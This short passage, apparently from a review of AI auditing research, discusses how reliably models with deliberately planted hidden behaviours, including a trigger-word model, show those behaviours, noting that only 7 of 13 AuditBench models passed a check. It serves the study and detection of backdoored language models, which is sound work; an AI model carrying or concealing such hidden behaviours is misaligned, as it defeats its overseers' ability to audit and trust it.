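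A planted behaviour can serve as a known answer only if the model shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so a tool that found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

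Even a reliable planted behaviour may be only part of the reason for a model's answer. The answers of the trigger-word model in an earlier section, for example, also depended on the rest of the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that narrow training plants these behaviours, and that results vary with how the training was done. It is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours would also find those a model picked up in ordinary training.
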